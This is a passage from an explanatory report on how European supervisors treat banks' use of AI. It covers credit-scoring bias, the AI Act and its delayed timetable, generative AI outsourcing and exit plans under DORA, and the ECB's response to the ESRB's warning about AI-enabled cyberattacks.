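In the invented bank, for example, branch managers used to lend to self-employed people only if they knew the business well. Only 2% of those borrowers defaulted. Based on this data, the tool rates self-employed applicants as low-risk and approves many whom no branch manager would have accepted, and 5% of them default. On €50 million of such loans, the bank has priced in losses of €0.6 million but loses €1.5 million. The extra €0.9 million cancels out everything the tool saved through better accuracy.

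A prudential supervisor has much less reason to act when the tool wrongly treats a group as risky. The bank loses some good business and the rejected applicants may suffer serious harm, but the bank's solvency is hardly in danger.

### Confidence and inspection findings

Many of the workshop banks thought they were well equipped to use AI and manage its risks. Machado partly agreed, since banks have decades of experience with complex models, validation and demanding supervisors. But Machado also said that banks cannot deal with the changes AI brings just by expanding their existing frameworks, and that they still need to do more on accountability, senior management oversight and independent challenge. Singh and colleagues also thought the second and third lines of defence might need further development.

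Neither account gives the number of banks with split ownership or weak challenge, so it is impossible to say how common these problems are. The evidence that banks struggle to measure benefits is stronger, because the banks' own reports are consistent with inspectors' findings. Banks in the workshops reported greater accuracy, lower fraud losses and fewer false alarms, but had difficulty putting a financial value on these gains. On-site inspectors, who had examined banks' digital strategies for four consecutive years, had repeatedly found that banks struggled to monitor the financial impact of digital projects.

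Inspection findings, unlike workshop answers, can lead to legally binding measures. In its 2025 SREP results, the ECB (2025) reported using such measures against severe weaknesses found during inspections, although it was referring to inspections in general rather than those on AI.

### Where the AI Act comes in

The hypothetical tool scores individuals, so it falls under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which include requirements for data, documentation and human oversight. These rules would not cover a tool that scores only companies, and the banks at the workshop thought the rules were unlikely to cover most of their fraud-detection systems.

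National market surveillance authorities, not the ECB, enforce the AI Act. To limit duplication, the Act treats a bank as meeting some of the Act's duties, such as monitoring a system in use, if the bank complies with similar duties under financial services law. The *Opinion of the European Central Bank of 13 March 2026* (2026) welcomed this principle but noted that banking supervisors have a different mandate and generally will not or cannot check whether a bank complies with the Act. They also lack an explicit legal basis for telling the market surveillance authority if they find poor governance of a scoring tool. The Act mainly provides for information to go to the ECB, and the ECB asked legislators to let it share information in return.

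It made these comments on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Commission proposal of November 2025 to simplify the Act. It also asked legislators to expressly exclude logistic regression and similar models from the high-risk category when banks use them on their own for credit scoring. The ECB argued that these models have a limited and stable set of parameters and are already subject to extensive supervision, so the extra rules would add costs without much reducing risk. The argument is persuasive on opacity, but a regression trained on biased data can reject the same applicants as a tree-based model. The bias is easier to find in a regression because the model is transparent, but someone still has to check for it.

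Banks' main objection is that the rules overlap, and the ECB largely agrees about credit scoring. The AI Act does not treat models that calculate capital requirements as high-risk, but the CRR's use test ties those models closely to lending decisions. Two authorities may therefore examine nearly the same model, probably at different times, and give conflicting guidance. For instance, a market surveillance authority might want a bank to remove an input that disadvantages an ethnic minority, while the ECB asks why the lending model no longer matches the capital model. The ECB called for better coordination but acknowledged that sharing information would not completely remove the root cause.

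Timing was another complaint. The German Banking Industry Committee supported simplification and pointed out that the high-risk rules were due to apply soon, on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the final text of the Omnibus in June 2026. According to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products. *The Digital Omnibus Regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, on the consultancy blog banking.vision, notes that the delay leaves some safeguards for fundamental rights incomplete for longer.

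Under the old timetable, eight of the 13 banks in the workshops had already assessed their own compliance with the Act, and three more planned to do so by the end of 2025. These assessments typically relied on the developers' view of their own systems or on whether the bank's policies covered the Act's requirements. An ECB supervisor would probably not accept either as independent challenge. The CRD's governance rules, unlike the Act's high-risk rules, already apply to the hypothetical bank's tool.

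## Generative AI, outside providers and AI-enabled cyberattacks

Most of the banks in the ECB's 2025 workshops had built their own models for credit scoring and fraud detection. For generative AI, banks often rent a system from one of a few large companies, which Machado called a "step change in dependencies". These systems rely heavily on the cloud, and the general-purpose models they are built on are not fully transparent to the bank.

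A bank that has built its own model to predict loan defaults can inspect the training data and keep an old version running for as long as it likes. When a bank rents a language model, the provider decides when to change it, what to charge and when to withdraw it. The ECB therefore asks where the bank's data go and how the bank would cope without the provider, as well as whether the model works well.

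### Where banks use it

Machado named three main areas where banks use generative AI. IT staff use it to write code, handle incidents and maintain systems. Lawyers and policy staff use it to review contracts and interpret regulations. Banks also use it in customer support and to help their own staff find information. Machado gave no figures for each area. IT work may well be the riskiest, although customers never see it. A lawyer who knows the contract will probably notice a bad summary, but faulty code in a payment system could stop thousands of payments before anyone finds the cause.

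The ECB has said very little about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Machado mentioned the "rapid emergence of generative and agentic AI" but set out no separate expectations for agents. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, notes in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026) that financial institutions find it hard to know where and how they are using AI, including in internal agents.

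In its July 2025 guide on cloud outsourcing, the ECB (2025) recommends that banks track users with privileged access in real time, withdraw rights that users don't need and name an owner for each role. An AI agent that can restart a payment server has privileged access just as an engineer does, so a bank could sensibly apply the same controls to it. These controls limit which systems the agent can reach, but they do little about bad decisions it makes within those limits.

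The ECB planned workshops for 2026 to show supervisors how banks use generative AI, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. The ECB does not appear to have published any findings from them by early December 2026. It has published the share of banks that use generative AI, and Machado's list of uses, but not how many banks depend on the same few models or for which functions.

### Duties under DORA and the cloud guide

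DORA covers IT services from outside companies in general, which should include a rented language model. The ECB's narrower guide deals with cloud services and doesn't mention AI, but Machado pointed to it when discussing generative AI. The ECB also applies the guide to providers that are not cloud companies if they rely on cloud services that underpin a bank's critical or important functions.

A function is critical or important if its failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its ability to comply with the law. Some of the strictest duties, including exit plans, apply only to services that support such functions. A tool that summarises meetings probably doesn't support one. A customer-service assistant may not at first either, but it could once the bank has cut most of its call-centre staff.

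The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2025) explains that "should" and "ensure" in the guide refer to duties in existing law, while "good practice" means a recommendation.

| Stage | What DORA and its detailed rules require | What the ECB recommends in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | A risk analysis, including the risk of depending too much on one provider | Checks on the provider's controls and the bank's own expertise; attention to price rises and falling quality |
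| Subcontractors | A clear view of the risks in the chain behind critical or important functions | The same contractual duties for subcontractors that support those functions |
| Data | Encryption in storage, in transit and, where feasible, in use | A list of countries where data may go; encryption keys that the bank shares with no other customer |
| Audit | No permanent reliance on outside audit reports alone | Joint inspections with other banks |
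| Sudden loss of service | A continuity policy, backups and yearly tests | A plan for losing some or all cloud services at once |
| Exit | For critical or important functions, an exit strategy and a realistic, tested plan | An independent check of the plan and a list of alternative providers |

Suppose a bank buys a customer-service assistant from a small software company. The software company uses a language model from an AI developer, which runs it on a cloud company's servers. Before signing, the bank should ask what happens if the developer doubles its price or retires the model. It also needs to know whether it will get enough information to control the risks, because the software company may know little more about the model than the bank does.

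The bank has a contract with only one of the three companies. It can require the software company to pass its terms down the chain, but a small firm has little power to impose them on a large cloud provider. During the consultation, the European Association of Public Banks told the ECB that even among banks, only "a few select key institutions" could probably negotiate individual clauses about access to cloud systems. The ECB replied that it had not meant individual clauses, and in the final guide it asks banks only to consider adding the clauses.

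The chain of subcontractors can also hide how much a bank depends on a single provider. The bank might buy a coding tool, a contract checker and a chatbot from three companies and later find that all three products use the same model. The ECB strongly advises banks to regularly review their dependence on each provider, including for services they receive through subcontractors.

Customers will type account details into the assistant. The model normally has to process readable text, so encryption in storage and in transit does not determine who could see those details during processing. The bank must rely partly on the contract and on the law of the country where the processing takes place. The Dutch Banking Federation asked the ECB what to do if that law lets the authorities demand data from a provider and forbid the provider to tell the bank. The ECB answered that it expects banks to monitor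 providers "whenever possible", within the law. This is realistic, but a bank cannot monitor disclosures that its provider must keep secret, so it may be safer to keep the most sensitive data out of the assistant.

According to CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*, the guide in effect makes compliance more complex for the largest banks, because the way they comply with DORA must also meet the ECB's expectations. In the consultation, AFME, a lobby group for banks in wholesale markets, accused the ECB of gold-plating the rules, or adding requirements beyond them. The ECB maintained that it was only explaining how it interprets DORA.

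### How concentrated are the providers?

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, denied that cloud services are concentrated. It pointed to 11 competitors and cited a forecast that the cloud would account for less than 15% of IT spending in 2023. The ECB replied that banks' own outsourcing registers showed a threat of growing concentration among a few major providers, especially when it counted subcontractors.

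Both could be right, since a market can have many sellers while most large banks choose the same three. The ECB's evidence is more relevant because it concerns the banks that the ECB supervises, although the ECB's reply gave no numbers. AWS's argument is also weaker for the most capable AI models because, according to the ESRB, only a small number of companies develop them and the leading ones are concentrated outside the EU.

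Providers also disputed that using several providers makes a bank safer. Bitkom, a German technology association, said this adds complexity and gives attackers more ways in. DORA does not require banks to use more than one provider, and the ECB said banks were free to choose other measures. A bank could keep a second language model provider in reserve and send it no customer data until it is needed, which would avoid some of the extra exposure.

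DORA also provides for direct oversight of critical technology providers, which PwC Legal expected to begin in 2026. This should help with problems no single bank can solve, such as getting a large cloud provider to change its practices. How much it helps with generative AI will depend on whether the authorities also treat AI developers as critical providers.

### Can a bank leave?

A language model is in some ways easier to replace than a bank's main accounting system, because it takes in and produces text, and the bank can keep its records elsewhere. But a new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank has to adapt and retest every tool that uses the model.

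Suppose a bank has built 30 tools on one model, and moving each tool to another model takes one team four weeks. With five teams, the move takes 24 weeks. If the provider gives only 13 weeks' notice, each team can move only three tools in time, leaving 15 unmoved. The ECB recommends a notice period that fits the exit plan. If the bank can't get one, it should at least decide in advance which 15 tools matter most.

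At a minimum, the ECB expects banks to test an exit plan through an in-depth review on paper by people who know the technology. It also recommends periodic tests of the most critical steps. For a language model, part of a real test is easy to run, because the bank can put last month's customer questions to the alternative model and have staff compare the answers.

The strongest objections in the consultation concerned exits from providers in a crisis. ECIIA, a confederation of internal auditors' institutes, and the Italian Banking Association said it was "quite impossible" to leave a provider under stress or without its cooperation. They argued that a bank has to recover from an outage within hours, while an exit takes months, and that it could do both only by running parallel systems at double the cost. The ECB replied that preparing for such an exit meant having a continuity policy and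 access to the necessary data, and that its good practices were recommendations.

That reply requires much less than a full exit within hours. The ECB recorded no amendment in response to the comment, but the final guide has no separate section on exit under stress. It covers a sudden cut-off under business continuity, where it says that a cloud provider is technically able to end any customer's service at any time. GBIC (2024) had also asked the ECB to describe the difficulty of finding another provider "if an exit is required and possible", and the ECB kept "required" but left out "and possible".

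The ECB was right to leave it out. A bank that can't exit needs to know this before it signs, while it can still decide not to use the service for anything critical. The fallback doesn't always need to be an equally good model. In a sudden outage, call-centre staff or a simple menu could replace the assistant for a few weeks, provided the bank still has enough staff. The bank could also run a less capable model on its own servers.

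Exit plans are least convincing when many banks need them at once. If a leading model becomes unavailable, its users will all turn to the few alternatives, which may not have enough capacity. A second provider from the same country also wouldn't help much if a political dispute cut off both. Plans that are sensible for each bank individually may therefore not work together. The ECB can check for this by comparing the plans, but it can't create more providers.

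### AI as a threat from outside

On 7 July 2026 the ESRB published its warning about the most capable AI models, and the ECB published a letter from Buch to the chief executives of all significant institutions. According to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), its General Board had rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June. The warning is general and imposes no duties on banks, but the ESRB wants supervisors to reflect its concerns in their work.

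The ESRB's main concern is that AI leaves less time to fix software weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. Software companies often get 90 days to fix a weakness before the person who found it makes it public. Experts used to need days or weeks to write code that exploits a weakness, but the newest AI models can do it in minutes or hours. These models are also likely to find more weaknesses, so banks will have more fixes to install.

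Banks test these fixes, known as patches, because a faulty one can cause an outage. Suppose a bank can test 50 critical patches a week and 200 arrive at once. Testing them all would take four weeks, but attackers may need only hours to exploit the flaws. The bank can leave some systems exposed or cut back on testing, and either choice could interrupt its services. The ESRB expects AI to strengthen banks' defences eventually, but it thinks attackers will benefit more in the short to medium term.

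Incident data so far show little sign of this. A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026) cites a June report by the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. They found relatively few cybersecurity incidents among the major IT incidents that firms had reported under DORA. Because these are past incidents, they are weaker evidence about attacks that use newer models. The widespread weaknesses that Walker reported from the latest SREP suggest that many banks are not well prepared for more or faster attacks.

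### What the ECB asked banks to do

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told banks to assess the threat "without delay" and to set out measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines in the action plans due by 31 October. The immediate work is mostly familiar. Banks should know what software they have, including open-source components, and reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach over the internet. They should install patches faster and watch more closely for intruders. Boards should check whether budgets and staffing are enough for this work.

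Over the longer term, Buch wants banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences. Banks should divide their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, replace outdated systems, and rehearse for fast, large-scale attacks and the loss of a cloud service. Buch also suggests that banks consider whether their lending policies reflect the new risks, presumably because a serious cyberattack may leave a company unable to repay its loans.

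Buch based these requests on DORA and said that AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones. A&O Shearman still called the letter a "material escalation" of supervisory expectations. The law had not changed, but each bank now had to commit to dates and measures that its Joint Supervisory Team could check. To free up staff, the ECB moved the deadline for its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections and other supervisory work case by case. It did not relax its demand that banks fix known weaknesses in IT security.

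Outside providers make the work harder because a bank can patch its own systems overnight but has to wait for a software company to fix a rented one. Buch said banks remain fully accountable for such services and that their contracts should allow for urgent fixes. The bank with the customer-service assistant would therefore need to know how quickly all three companies in the chain can respond.

Buch also encouraged banks to use AI in their defences, with human oversight and after assessing the risks. But developers have restricted access to some of the most powerful models, and TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that euro area banks therefore lack the same advanced security tools. The ESRB called for measures to give the EU adequate access. Until banks have that access, supervisors can't reasonably expect them to match attackers who have obtained a stronger model. Wider access would also make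 banks depend on the same few AI companies for their security as well as their chatbots.

### The action plans

The ECB wants to use its assessment of the plans to identify areas for improvement, and it said in November that it would share good practices with the industry. It does not appear to have published its conclusions by early December. Each Joint Supervisory Team will discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress.

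Comparing the plans should reveal gaps, such as a missing deadline for replacing old systems, but it can't show whether the banks' promises are realistic. If a bank promises to install critical patches within 48 hours, its supervisors will need to see records of how long recent patches took, including those from outside providers.

Smaller banks did not receive the letter, but A&O Shearman expects national supervisors to make similar demands of them. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities are working with national authorities to clarify what they expect from financial firms. The ESRB warned that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system, and smaller banks generally have less money and fewer specialists for their defences.
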